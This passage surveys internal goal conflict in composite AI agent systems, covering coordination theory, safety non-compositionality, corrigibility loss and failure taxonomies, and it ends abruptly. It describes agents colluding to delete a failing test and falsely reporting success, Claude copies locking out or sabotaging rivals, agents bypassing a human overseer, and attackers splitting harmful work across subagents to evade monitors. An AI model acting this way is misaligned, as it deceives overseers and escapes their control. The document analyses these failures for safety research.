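# Internal goal conflict in multi-component AI agent systems

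## What composite agents are and how their parts can conflict

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, a system trained to produce text, also chooses actions. The agent opens files, runs code or sends messages, reads the result, and chooses the next action. Many agents are now composite systems, meaning they have several components. One component divides the work, others carry out the pieces, and another checks the result. Each component is a separate model call or conversation with its own instructions, and all of them serve the same task.

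The system goal is what the people who deploy a composite system want from it as a whole, including the limits they expect it to respect. A component's local objective is what that component actually works towards. The local objectives together may not achieve the system goal, either because two components conflict or because the components agree fully but leave out something the deployer asked for.

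### How the parts fit together

A language model by itself only turns text into more text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) defines an agent as the model plus a "harness", the code that writes the model's prompts, runs the tools it calls, tracks the state of the work and repeats the cycle. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, uses "harness" only for the loop and "scaffold" for the extra tools, memory and planning aids. Here, "scaffold" covers both, meaning all the software that gives a model tools, memory, a role and a loop in which to act.

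A developer makes a composite system by running that loop several times with different instructions. An orchestrator divides the task, hands out the pieces and gathers the results. A subagent works on one piece in its own conversation. A critic judges another component's output. Tools, such as a search function or a program that runs tests, are ordinary software with no objective of their own, though the component using them has one.

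Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives developers practical reasons for this division: subagents keep the clutter of a side task out of the main conversation, work in parallel, carry specialised instructions and can have fewer permissions than the agent that started them. Using a critic also assumes that checking work is easier than producing it, as with a sudoku. This assumption can fail in live systems, leaving the critic with much less evidence to judge by. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how users of such systems rely on quirks that no test covers, and how verifying a change can be harder than writing it.

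Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected agents to one another. Coding tools were an exception, with an orchestrator starting workers in parallel. The same arrangement can scale to large teams. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a lead agent and 999 helpers that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents shared a code repository and a database in which they claimed tasks and left notes.

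### One small task, and who sees what

Suppose the developer of a small online bookshop asks a composite coding agent for a button that lets customers download their past orders as a spreadsheet. She says the file must leave out delivery addresses, because many orders are gifts sent to other people's addresses.

The orchestrator reads her request and the shop's code, then writes two assignments. Coder A will write the server program that builds the file, and coder B will put the button on the customer's account page. When both have finished, a reviewer reads the changes and passes them or sends them back.

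A component "sees" its context, which is the text the scaffold places in front of the model. The orchestrator sees the developer's message and, later, a final report from each coder. The files coder A opened and the attempts it abandoned stay in coder A's own conversation. Coder A never sees the developer's message. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the guide for its coding agent Claude Code, a subagent normally starts with a description of its role, the orchestrator's summary of the task, and the project's standing rules. If neither the summary nor the rules mention the gift addresses, coder A has no obvious way to find out that the addresses matter.

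Some subagents start with more or less context than usual. A "forked" subagent inherits the whole earlier conversation. Two of the built-in research subagents skip the project rules for speed, so Anthropic advises users to restate any rule such a subagent needs. Subagents can also start their own subagents, down to five levels, which puts up to five summaries between the request and the work.

The reviewer is typically allowed to read and search the code but not change it. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests asking for a reviewer that has not seen the previous discussion, so that it reviews the work without bias. But such a reviewer will also not know the developer's condition about addresses unless someone repeats it.

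### Where a component's objective comes from

These components can have different objectives even though one owner set them all up for one purpose. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats a single owner deploying several agents on a joint task as perhaps the most likely case in which agents share a goal. But the owner's purpose reaches each component only indirectly, and other objectives can enter at four points.

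Instructions are the plainest source of a component's goals. If the orchestrator tells coder A to include every field the shop stores about an order, coder A will work towards completeness. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) built four simulated settings in which several users shared a resource, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. The separate agents also had to exchange messages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from their representing different people.

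Context can change a component's objective even when its instructions stay the same. Reid and colleagues describe agents that drift from their assigned task as a conversation grows long. A coder that has spent hours on one failing test may end up trying to make the test pass by any means and lose sight of the button. Missing context matters too, because a component tends to assume whatever is usual. In an example Reid and colleagues constructed, a booking agent receives a travel request with no departure city, assumes the traveler is an executive flying from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport.

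Training alone can make two components incompatible, with no sign of this in their prompts. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of a model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. When paired in simulated traffic, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Both copies had the same goal, so their conflict was over conventions.

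The last source is a component's peers. Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and Reid and colleagues report that this habit carries over to other agents, so a component shifts towards the others' apparent view even when that view is wrong. For example, a reviewer that reads three confident reports of success may start looking for reasons to approve.

### Four ways the bookshop job can go wrong

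Suppose first that coder A publishes the spreadsheet under the name "export" while coder B's button requests "download" from the server. Each part works on its own, but the button does nothing. This is miscoordination, in which components share a goal but fail to achieve it because of missing information, unclear roles or poor communication. Hammond and colleagues specify that sharing a goal means having *identical* preferences over outcomes. Two agents that each want to win the same prize have matching goals in a sense, but they are rivals because each prefers a different winner.

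In a second version, the orchestrator tells coder A to include every stored field and tells coder B to keep personal details out of anything the account page delivers. Coder B removes the address column from the file. Coder A finds its file incomplete and restores the column, and the cycle repeats. This is goal conflict, in which two components have local objectives that can't both be met. Hammond and colleagues use the word "conflict" differently, for any outcome among agents with partly differing goals that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. Their definition places conflict in the wasteful result. For a composite system, it helps to place it earlier, in the objectives, because two components can have incompatible objectives long before a task makes them interfere with each other.

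In a third version, a test fails because the export crashes for customers with very long order histories. Coder A proposes deleting the test. The reviewer knows why the test was there but agrees, and reports to the orchestrator that all tests pass. Components that cooperate against the system goal are colluding. Hammond and colleagues define collusion for competitive settings such as markets, where cooperation is unwelcome. Most of a composite system is not such a setting, but cooperation is also unwelcome between a worker and its critic, because the critic is useful only as long as it does not side with the worker.

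In the last version, the orchestrator's summaries leave out the condition about addresses, and the reviewer's instructions cover security and code quality. The finished button produces a spreadsheet with the home address of everyone who ever received a gift, even though no component disagrees with another or misunderstands its assignment. A dropped constraint is a part of the system goal that no component's instructions include, so no component pursues it. The three-way scheme of Hammond and colleagues sorts failures by the agents' objectives and has no separate category for failures that occur because no agent has the relevant objective. Reid and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call a task verification gap, in which each agent checks its own piece but none checks the result against what the user asked for.

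### Telling them apart

These failures can look alike from outside. A spreadsheet full of addresses might come from a dropped constraint, a conflict that coder A won, or a reviewer that noticed the addresses and didn't report them. Investigators can tell these apart by rerunning the job with one change, either supplying the information a component lacked or changing its instructions, and checking whether the component acts differently.

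| Failure | Supply the missing facts | Change the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination: "export" against "download" | The failure ends | No need |
| Goal conflict: every field against no personal details | The coders may stop and report the clash, but they still cannot both succeed | The failure ends once one instruction gives way |
| Collusion: the deleted test | Nothing changes, since both already know | It may end; if it persists, look to training or to what the two tell each other |
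| Dropped constraint: the gift addresses | Facts about the code or the other components make no difference | The failure ends when some component's instructions carry the rule |

Hammond and colleagues point out that if agents have the same preferences and can talk, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, because the leader gains nothing by lying and the followers gain nothing by deviating. *Institutional AI* (2026) concludes that shared standards and better error handling can reduce miscoordination, whereas conflict and collusion follow from the agents' objectives. It also argues that agents will inevitably misbehave wherever misbehaviour maximises their utility. That claim assumes agents that maximise a fixed utility, so it is too strong for a coding agent whose objective came from a prompt and would change with the next one.

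The test is imperfect because facts and instructions both reach a language model as text, and "the addresses belong to other people" is arguably part fact and part instruction. Models are also sensitive to small changes of wording, so a rerun needs to be repeated several times and compared with runs in which only the wording changes. The distinction is still worth making despite these difficulties. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating, but warn that greater capability may make the outcomes of conflict and collusion worse.

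### What it means for a component to have a goal

None of this requires coder A to *want* anything in the way a person does. Reid and colleagues say that an agent "plans" when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them, without implying understanding or intent. "Goal" works the same way. To say that coder A has the goal of a complete file is to predict that it will restore a missing column and will try another route if the first one fails. The prediction can be wrong, and a single action is weak evidence of a goal. A reviewer that passes bad code may be trying to finish quickly, or it may have missed the fault.

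Copies of one model can oppose each other because behaviour depends on context as well as trained weights, and each running copy has its own context. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers started three copies of the same model and told each to move the same program into a different programming language. Only one version could end up running, so the three were rivals for the length of that task despite their identical training. That training may still make them alike in other ways. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) notes that the same research found that agents built on one model make correlated choices and tend to repeat each other's poor decisions. A coder and a reviewer that are copies of one model can therefore have opposed assignments and still miss the same mistakes.

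### What coherence would look like

A composite system is coherent to the degree that its actions can be read as serving one consistent set of goals. In the bookshop example, someone reviewing the finished changes would find a working button and no addresses, and perhaps signs of a dispute. If coders A and B discovered that their instructions clashed and took the problem to the orchestrator, which settled it by going back to the developer's request, the dispute would have made the system more coherent.

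The absence of visible conflict is weak evidence that a system's components share a goal. A system that changes no code never contradicts itself, but its inaction is consistent with any goal and produces nothing useful. A system in which one component overpowers the rest is harder to judge, because its actions may be perfectly consistent. *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！Anthropic：一个AI安全，一群AI未必*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), describes how the contests over the programming language ended: in some runs one agent locked the others out, in some the rivals all became passive, in some they negotiated a truce, and in some they never reached a settlement. After a lockout, a single program runs without visible conflict, but the winner is whichever agent used its permissions first, regardless of which language the owner would have chosen.

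Hierarchy is not a defect in itself. Anthropic observes that agents currently work well together when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and result, but struggle when they interact as long-term peers with no clear ranking. An orchestrator that decides for every agent can make a system coherent, provided it works toward the whole system goal and can still change course when a reviewer reports gift addresses in the file.

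## Theory: why well-behaved parts need not make a well-behaved whole

An orchestrator and its subagents can all work towards the whole system's goal and still fail to achieve it. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have proved several versions of this result, each with its own definition of good behaviour. These proofs are relevant to the practical shortcut of testing each component separately and assuming that the assembled system will behave as well as its parts.

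### One payoff, different information

Marschak and Radner (1958), in *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2*, studied groups whose members want the same thing. Radner (2018) defined a team as a group whose members have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may know different things. Their theory covers how to allocate decisions and information among the members, and which rules the members should then follow.

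An invented case shows how a team can fail even when its components share the same goal. Suppose the bookshop's developer now wants the file to keep delivery addresses on ordinary orders and omit them on gifts, and that 30% of orders are gifts. One component reads the orders and can identify the gifts, but a second component writes the file without that information. The team scores 1 for each order it handles correctly and 0 for each mistake. Without a message from the first component, the second does best to keep every address, for an average of 0.7. A one-word message about each order raises the average to 1. But if the time or computing needed for the message lowers the team's score by more than 0.3 per order, the best policy for the whole team is to send nothing and get three orders in ten wrong.

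Computer scientists model the same situation over many steps as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The model consists of a set of agents, the possible states of the world, each agent's possible actions and observations, the probabilities that link them, and a single reward for the whole team. Each agent must choose its actions using only local information. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that a lone agent can compress everything it has observed into one estimate of the state, but the members of a team generally cannot. Each of them would also need to estimate what the others have observed and will do.

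This makes the best joint plan hard to compute. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that planning for two or more such agents over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof concerns the hardest cases, and language-model components don't look for the best possible plan. For many tasks, a much worse plan is good enough.

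### When the members divide what they produce

Economists then dropped the assumption that everyone shares the goal. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) considered an organisation whose payoff reflects the preferences of its head, who must get the other members to serve those preferences. In 1982 Bengt Holmström proved that a team cannot solve this problem just by dividing its output among its members. In his model, workers choose how hard to work, nobody can observe any one worker's effort, and the team shares out everything it produces. No way of sharing the output makes the efficient level of effort a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no member can gain by changing only their own.

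In a simple example, four workers produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and each receives a quarter of it. An effort of e costs the worker e²/2. Extra effort raises the worker's own share by only a quarter of what it adds to output, while the worker's cost rises at the rate e, so each worker stops at e = 0.25. Output is then 1, total costs are 0.125, and the surplus of output over costs is 0.875. The surplus would be largest if each worker chose an effort of 1, when output would be 4, total costs 2 and the surplus 2.

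Dividing the output unequally doesn't help. A worker will choose an effort of 1 only if they keep all the output that their last bit of effort adds, but any increase in output can go in full to only one of the four workers. Holmström's remedy was an outsider who can withhold the output, for example by paying each worker 1 if output reaches 4 and nothing if it falls short. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to work at full effort, although it is also an equilibrium for everyone to do nothing.

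The designer of a composite system can solve this problem more easily than an employer can. Reward in training is only a number, so the designer can credit each of the four components with the entire output of 4, while an employer would have to pay out 16. Each component then gains the full value of its own effort and chooses an effort of 1. Holmström's result applies to AI components only if the designer splits the reward among them, cannot tell which component contributed what, and penalizes each component for its own effort, such as through a penalty on long answers. Components that only follow prompts have no reward to split. Full credit also doesn't supply missing information, so the component that writes the bookshop's file may receive the whole team's reward and still lack the information about which orders are gifts.

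### Consistent judges, inconsistent verdict

Giving all the components the same information and letting them vote can still go wrong, as the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed. In their best-known kind of example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
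|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that there was a contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant is not liable. Three AI reviewers can produce the same kind of inconsistency when they vote separately on whether the code is correct, whether it fits the request, and whether to approve it.

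List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can always deliver complete and consistent verdicts if it must accept any consistent set of individual opinions, treat all the judges alike, and settle every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone. A court can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the third, which makes the defendant liable, or by voting only on the third, which doesn't. An orchestrator that collects reviewers' votes has to make the same choice, and the choice can decide the outcome.

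Similar contradictions arise when each component answers only its own question. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, Kotawala (2026) asked four specialist components for the probability that the year's largest IPO of an American AI start-up would come from each one's assigned sector. The four sectors covered every possibility, but no specialist knew that. Each gave a reasonable-looking number, and the numbers added up to 2.50 instead of 1. Someone who bets on every outcome at the odds such forecasts imply is certain to lose money. For example, if the only two candidates are each given a probability of 0.6, 60 cents seems a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if its candidate wins. Buying both tickets costs $1.20 and returns only $1.

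Kotawala proves that when each component supplies its own part of the answer, consistent components guarantee a consistent whole only if no logical constraint connects one component's questions with another's. If every specialist had answered all four questions consistently, averaging their answers would have kept the total at 1, but it would have taken four times as many queries. In tests with four language models on 1,876 groups of related questions, the assembled forecasts broke the constraints in 33 to 94% of groups. Kotawala tried giving the models search results, telling them how the questions were related, and asking another model to combine the answers, but each of these failed or made things worse. A calculation that moves the forecasts to the nearest consistent set did repair them, but it needs a list of the constraints.

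### Does a coherent agent need a single goal?

The usual argument that a coherent agent must act as if it had one utility function, meaning a numerical score for outcomes, is that it would otherwise be open to certain loss. An agent that prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. In "Why Subagents?" (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that this argument assumes the agent can rank any two outcomes. His counterexample was a committee in which every member has a utility function and a veto. The committee accepts a change only if no member loses by it, so no series of trades can leave it worse off. Yet no single utility function describes the committee, because it may refuse to swap X for Y and also refuse to swap Y for X, and where it ends up depends on where it started.

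Wentworth later argued against his own conclusion. In "Why Not Subagents?" (2023), he and David Lorell pointed out that such a committee passes up gains that all its members would want. Suppose one member scores a program's speed and the other its reliability. Change X adds 3 points to the first score and takes 1 from the second, while change Y takes 1 from the first and adds 3 to the second. The committee vetoes both. But if the members expect to meet X and Y equally often, each can expect to gain an average of 1 point per decision by agreeing in advance to accept both. With this agreement, the committee behaves, on these choices, like one agent maximising the sum of the two scores. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expected agents that can make such agreements to move towards a single utility function.

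The members can make this agreement only if they can foresee the choices they will face, broadly agree on how likely each is, and keep to the agreement when it works against them. A subagent whose conversation ends with its assignment can do little of this. The deployer may also not want such an agreement. A security reviewer with a veto would be failing at its job if it accepted one security hole in exchange for three gains in speed, so a committee that passes up some improvements may be the better design.

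The debate takes the members' goals as given. In "Embedded Agency" (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant asked how a designer could give an agent's parts suitable goals, a problem they called subsystem alignment. To get useful work from a part, a designer usually gives it a smaller goal than the whole agent has. The part may help if it pursues that goal weakly, but if it is very skilled, it may achieve the goal at the expense of everything else. For example, a component told to make all tests pass could do so by deleting the tests.

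Demski and Garrabrant also worried about parts that a designer finds by searching through many candidates for one that performs well. The chosen part may pursue a goal of its own, and that goal may match the designer's only under the conditions of the search. The standard analogy is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced humans, who want many other things. "Embedded Agency" describes these problems but doesn't prove that they must occur.

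### Safe parts that are unsafe together

Even parts with no bad goals can be dangerous in combination. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves this with three capabilities, where the first two together produce a forbidden third. In the bookshop, coder A might be able to read customers' addresses and coder B to send files to outsiders. Neither can leak the addresses alone, but a system with both abilities can. The proof depends on the third capability requiring both of the others. If every capability followed from a single other one, anything two components could reach together, one of them could already reach alone. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have for decades studied how harmless permissions combine.

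The proof assumes that components automatically pool their capabilities and never lose one. Under these assumptions, adding a component can never make a system safer, so the model cannot represent a critic that blocks leaks. Spera concludes that better component design cannot fix the failure, but this holds only within the model. In practice, a better component could fix it, such as a coder B that refuses to send out files containing addresses. Spera also proposes testing the pooled capabilities instead of each component's own set. The test is fast, but someone must first list the forbidden outcomes and the ways in which capabilities combine.

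In *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) let the components send messages. One agent, the sender, sends a certain number and stops. Another, the receiver, runs a dangerous program if it receives its own secret number and otherwise stops. Each passes a safety test alone, because the sender never runs anything and the receiver never gets a message. Together they are unsafe exactly when their numbers match.

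Therefore, no list of approved agents can include both members of every safe pair without also including both members of an unsafe pair. Sender 1 is safe with receiver 2, and sender 2 is safe with receiver 1, so all four agents would have to be on the list. But sender 1 is unsafe with receiver 1. A more cautious list could avoid this problem by including only agents that would never run a dangerous program, whatever message they received, but it would exclude some harmless pairs.

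Franco and Gershenson's second construction also defeats the cautious list. One agent encodes an input, and another runs a program that does its harmful work on encoded inputs. Neither program is equivalent to the dangerous one, but run in sequence they compute exactly what it computes. A monitor on either agent alone would detect nothing forbidden, even if it could recognise the dangerous program perfectly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real case with a similar division of labour. Attackers known as GTG-1002 had Claude break their operation into harmless-looking subtasks, which they passed to other Claude subagents.

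A monitor that can read every agent's conversation must in effect check one large agent, which can also be very hard. Franco and Gershenson construct systems of agents that each remember only four items, so checking any single agent takes a fixed, short time. Checking the whole system is nevertheless PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They designed these systems to be as hard to check as possible, and an ordinary coding team may be much easier to check.

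Corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let a human stop or correct it, may also be lost when agents are combined. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) begins with a single agent that can act, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. The agent has more reason to wait when it is unsure whether the action would do good, because the human will probably block a bad one. It has less reason to wait when the human often makes mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let β measure how erratically the human chooses. The agent then waits as long as μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β.

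The next example has two agents, each with one advertising campaign, under the same marketing manager. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget, and the joint profit is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Everyone receives the same profit, but each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit for waiting is 0.5, which is above 0.48, so either agent would wait if the other were off. The table gives each agent's expected payoff, with agent 1's first.

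| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When both agents are waiting, agent 1 expects slightly more from launching its campaign (0.41) than from continuing to wait (0.39), because waiting would let the manager run only the other campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also expects more from launching (0.10) than from waiting (0.03). Both have now bypassed the manager, and neither would gain by going back to waiting alone, although both expected more when both waited. The agents want the same profit and differ only in their forecasts, so they fall just outside Radner's definition of a team, which requires common beliefs as well as common interests.

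If the joint value is the sum of the separate values, corrigibility carries over from each agent to the group, however many agents there are. A small departure from the sum can prevent this. An agent that expects 0.4 from its action will wait when alone. But if there is a bonus of 0.15 when both agents act, its action is worth 0.55 once the other has acted, which is above the limit.

The model assumes that the agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs, and can override the manager. Only the last assumption is easy for a designer to remove, since a scaffold can block unapproved actions. The definition of a corrigible group is strict. In the cyber-defence example from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two systems that could settle on both waiting, worth 6 to each, or on both acting, worth 3 to each. They count the pair as incorrigible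 because the systems could settle on acting.

### When correct pieces do fit together

A counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but a designer still needs to know when local checks are enough. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) gives an exact condition. Call situations look-alikes if whoever has to choose has the same information in all of them. A rule can guarantee a valid action if and only if every set of look-alikes has at least one valid action in common. The rule must choose the same action in all the look-alikes, so if it always works, that action is valid in all of them. Conversely, if they share a valid action, the rule can pick it. When no two of k look-alikes share a valid action, a random choice succeeds with probability at most 1/k in the worst case. Exchanging messages only among the components doesn't help, because it adds no new information.

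In the bookshop, coder A cannot tell a developer who wants the addresses from one who doesn't. Asking her is a valid action in either case, so coder A can avoid the mistake if the scaffold lets it ask.

Heng tested the theorem with logs of 60 changes to a shared setting. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol could read the whole log, it identified the current version in all 40 tasks. When Heng hid the last change, so that three answers were equally possible, the model got between 12 and 17 right, compared with about 13 expected from guessing. Longer reasoning, a second component acting as verifier, and a vote over five attempts did not raise the score significantly above chance. When Heng added one sentence stating the missing fact, the model again got all 40 right. In a companion study, Claude Haiku 5.5 did worse than chance because in 76 of 80 tasks it assumed the hidden change had made no difference.

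Components can also conflict when no facts are missing. Suppose one check requires A and B to match, another requires B and C to match, and a third requires A and C to differ. Any two of these checks can pass together, but all three cannot. Heng uses a theorem from database research to show that comparing components two at a time is enough to guarantee overall consistency exactly when the overlaps between them form a tree, with no loops. A chain from planner to coder to tester is a tree. So is a group of subagents that each reconcile their work only with an orchestrator, provided the orchestrator holds all the information they share. This is one reason a hierarchy can keep a system coherent. Three components that each share an interface with the other two form a loop, so comparing them in pairs does not guarantee that all three are consistent.

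Such loops cause problems in real data. Heng examined networks of links between formal vocabularies, in which each link marks two terms as having the same meaning. In 23 of 45 public networks, chains of links equated two distinct terms from one vocabulary, although no link looked wrong on its own. When one GPT-6 Sol agent reviewed all the links, no such clash remained in any of 40 tasks. When separate agents each reviewed one pair of vocabularies, 9 of the 40 merged results contained a clash. After a check of the entire network, the agents removed the clashes from all nine by deleting 47 links, but a standard measure of accuracy fell from 0.796 to 0.774.

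A limit on the whole team can also fail if nobody enforces it. Two components with a joint budget of 10 may each spend 6 and each believe that it is within the limit. Heng gave teams of a planner, an executor and a verifier a joint limit of 20 commands:

| What the scaffold did | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 of 5 |
| Showed everyone the running total | 4 of 5 |
| Refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 |
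| Gave each role a fixed quota | 0 of 5 |

The theorem about independent spending does not fully explain the overruns in the second row. A component that sees the current total, and acts when no other component is spending, has the information it needs to stop in time. Those overruns are evidence about how this model behaves, and a different model might do better. Staying within a limit also does not ensure that the work gets done. Across the three tasks in this experiment, teams whose scaffold enforced the rules passed every test in just 2 of 15 runs.

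Information can also go out of date. In simulated telephone support, Heng altered a fact after the agent had read it, and ordinary checks on company policy let the agent act on the old figure in all 10 runs. When Heng quietly undid a change the agent had made, agents with ordinary checks scored an average of 0.07 out of 1 because they treated the job as done. They scored 1.00 with a scaffold that monitored for such reversals and sent one notice.

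Most of the remaining studies are simulations without language models. In one, checks on pairs of components caught none of 600 planted translation errors, while a check that covered every loop caught them all. In another, a procedure for choosing what information to share avoided errors through several rule changes, at 28% of the cost of sharing everything. Two more suggest that an ordinary tool that already keeps the right records, such as a version number, works as well as Heng's general method. The last reanalyzes old test results and finds that removing the planner or the verifier lowered pass rates by 11 to 14 percentage points when the roles held different information. The experiments with agents were small, often with five runs per condition, and most used a single model.

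### From possible to common

A proof that safe parts can form an unsafe whole needs only one example, which may be very rare in practice. Some of the figures published with these proofs can be mistaken for failure rates. Spera reports that 42.6% of the tool-use records in two public collections contained a step that needed several earlier capabilities together. The counterexample relies on a step of this kind, but most such steps are harmless, like issuing an itinerary once a flight and a hotel are both booked. A record can therefore contain one without ending in anything unsafe. Agrawal and colleagues call the loss of corrigibility "the norm" across the ways of combining payoffs that they tried. Those are mathematical settings, and nobody has measured where real agents fall among them.

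Kotawala and Heng measured how often actual outputs contained contradictory forecasts and clashing vocabularies, but each rate covers one type of task with constraints that the researcher could write down. Estimating a rate for ordinary work requires watching teams do it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this on 12 business and software tasks in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Their transcripts suggest that subagents dropped ethical constraints while working on narrow pieces of the problem.

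## Failure logs and component tests: how much is conflict of goals?

The components of a composite system communicate in text, so the system leaves a written record of most of what it does. After a failed run, researchers can read this log and label what went wrong. Many later studies use the labels from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). One of the paper's three groups of failures is called "inter-agent misalignment", but most of the failures in it are simpler than agents working towards different ends.

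### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri and colleagues collected more than 1,600 logs from seven frameworks (ready-made kits for building composite systems) on tasks including programming and mathematics. Human experts first studied 150 logs and noted whatever went wrong, without a predefined list of failures. They then sorted their notes into 14 kinds of failure, which they called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

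After discussing earlier disagreements and revising the definitions, experts who labelled the same logs separately reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then labelled the whole collection. It was 94% accurate against the experts' labels, with a kappa of 0.77. The percentages below come mostly from the model's labels. Each is a share of all recorded failures, and one log can contain several failures.

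| Group | Share | Failures in the group |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Six failures, discussed below |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

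ChatDev, one of the seven frameworks, imitates a software company with a chief executive, programmers and reviewers. When asked for a chess program that accepts standard notation such as "Qd4", it produced one that expects pairs of coordinates, which counts as disobeying the task description. Its reviewers also tended to check whether the code compiled but not whether the game followed the rules of chess, which counts as a verification failure.

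The researchers then tried two repairs on each of two systems. For ChatDev, they first rewrote the prompts so that only the senior role in a conversation could end it. They then made the process loop until the chief technology officer confirmed that the programmers had dealt with every review. For AG2, a framework they used on mathematics problems, they first added a verification step to the prompt, then split the work among a solver, a coder and a verifier.

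| System and task | Original | New prompts | New structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDev, small software projects | 25.0% | 34.4% | 40.6% |
| ChatDev, short programming exercises | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| AG2 with GPT-4, mathematics | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o, mathematics | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |

The two repairs changed which component could end a conversation and which had to check the work, but gave no component a new purpose. They raised the success rate on the software projects by up to 15.6 percentage points, though the best version of ChatDev still failed on about three projects in five.

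### The inter-agent failures, one by one

The six failures in the misalignment group fit unevenly into the four kinds of breakdown from the bookshop example.

| Failure | Share of all failures | What the label covers | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | A dialogue restarts for no good reason and loses its progress | Miscoordination |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | A component acts on unclear or incomplete information | Miscoordination, or a dropped constraint |
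| Task derailment | 7.4% | A component drifts away from the intended objective | Possibly goal conflict |
| Information withholding | 0.85% | A component has important information and does not share it | Usually miscoordination |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | A component disregards what another has told it | Miscoordination or goal conflict |
| Mismatch of reasoning and action | 13.2% | A component does something other than what its reasoning led to | None of the four |

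After a conversation reset, the component has the same assignment but has lost information it needs. A component that fails to ask for information similarly has to work without it. If the missing information is one of the deployer's limits, such as the rule about gift addresses, the result is a dropped constraint.

Information withholding is usually less deliberate than the name suggests. In one log, a supervisor repeatedly tried to log in to an account with the wrong username. The component responsible for the phone had access to instructions that gave the username as the phone number, but it never passed this on, and the supervisor never asked. Both had the same interest in a successful login. The same label would apply to a component that withheld a fact to win a dispute or protect a partner.

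Ignored input also may or may not reflect goal conflict. It does if a coder agent disregards a review because acting on it would delay the coder's own assignment, but not if the coder overlooks the review in a very long context.

Of the six definitions, only task derailment mentions an objective. It covers any component that departs from the task it received, whether or not a second component has an incompatible aim. Derailment therefore involves a conflict of goals if a worker pursues something else while the orchestrator still pursues the original task, but not if the whole team shifts to the same new goal.

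The most common failure in the group, the mismatch between reasoning and action, happens inside one component. It would look the same in an agent working alone, so two-fifths of the "inter-agent" failures don't depend on a second agent. None of the six definitions describes collusion.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a paper on making such systems reliable, lists "conflicting objectives" as part of this group, but the closest phrase in the description by Cemri and colleagues is "conflicting behaviors". Two components with the same objective can behave in conflicting ways when they have different information. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the group more accurately, as breakdowns in coordination. Even if every case of derailment, withholding and ignored input were a goal conflict, they would make up only about 10% of all recorded failures.

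### What a log can show about a goal

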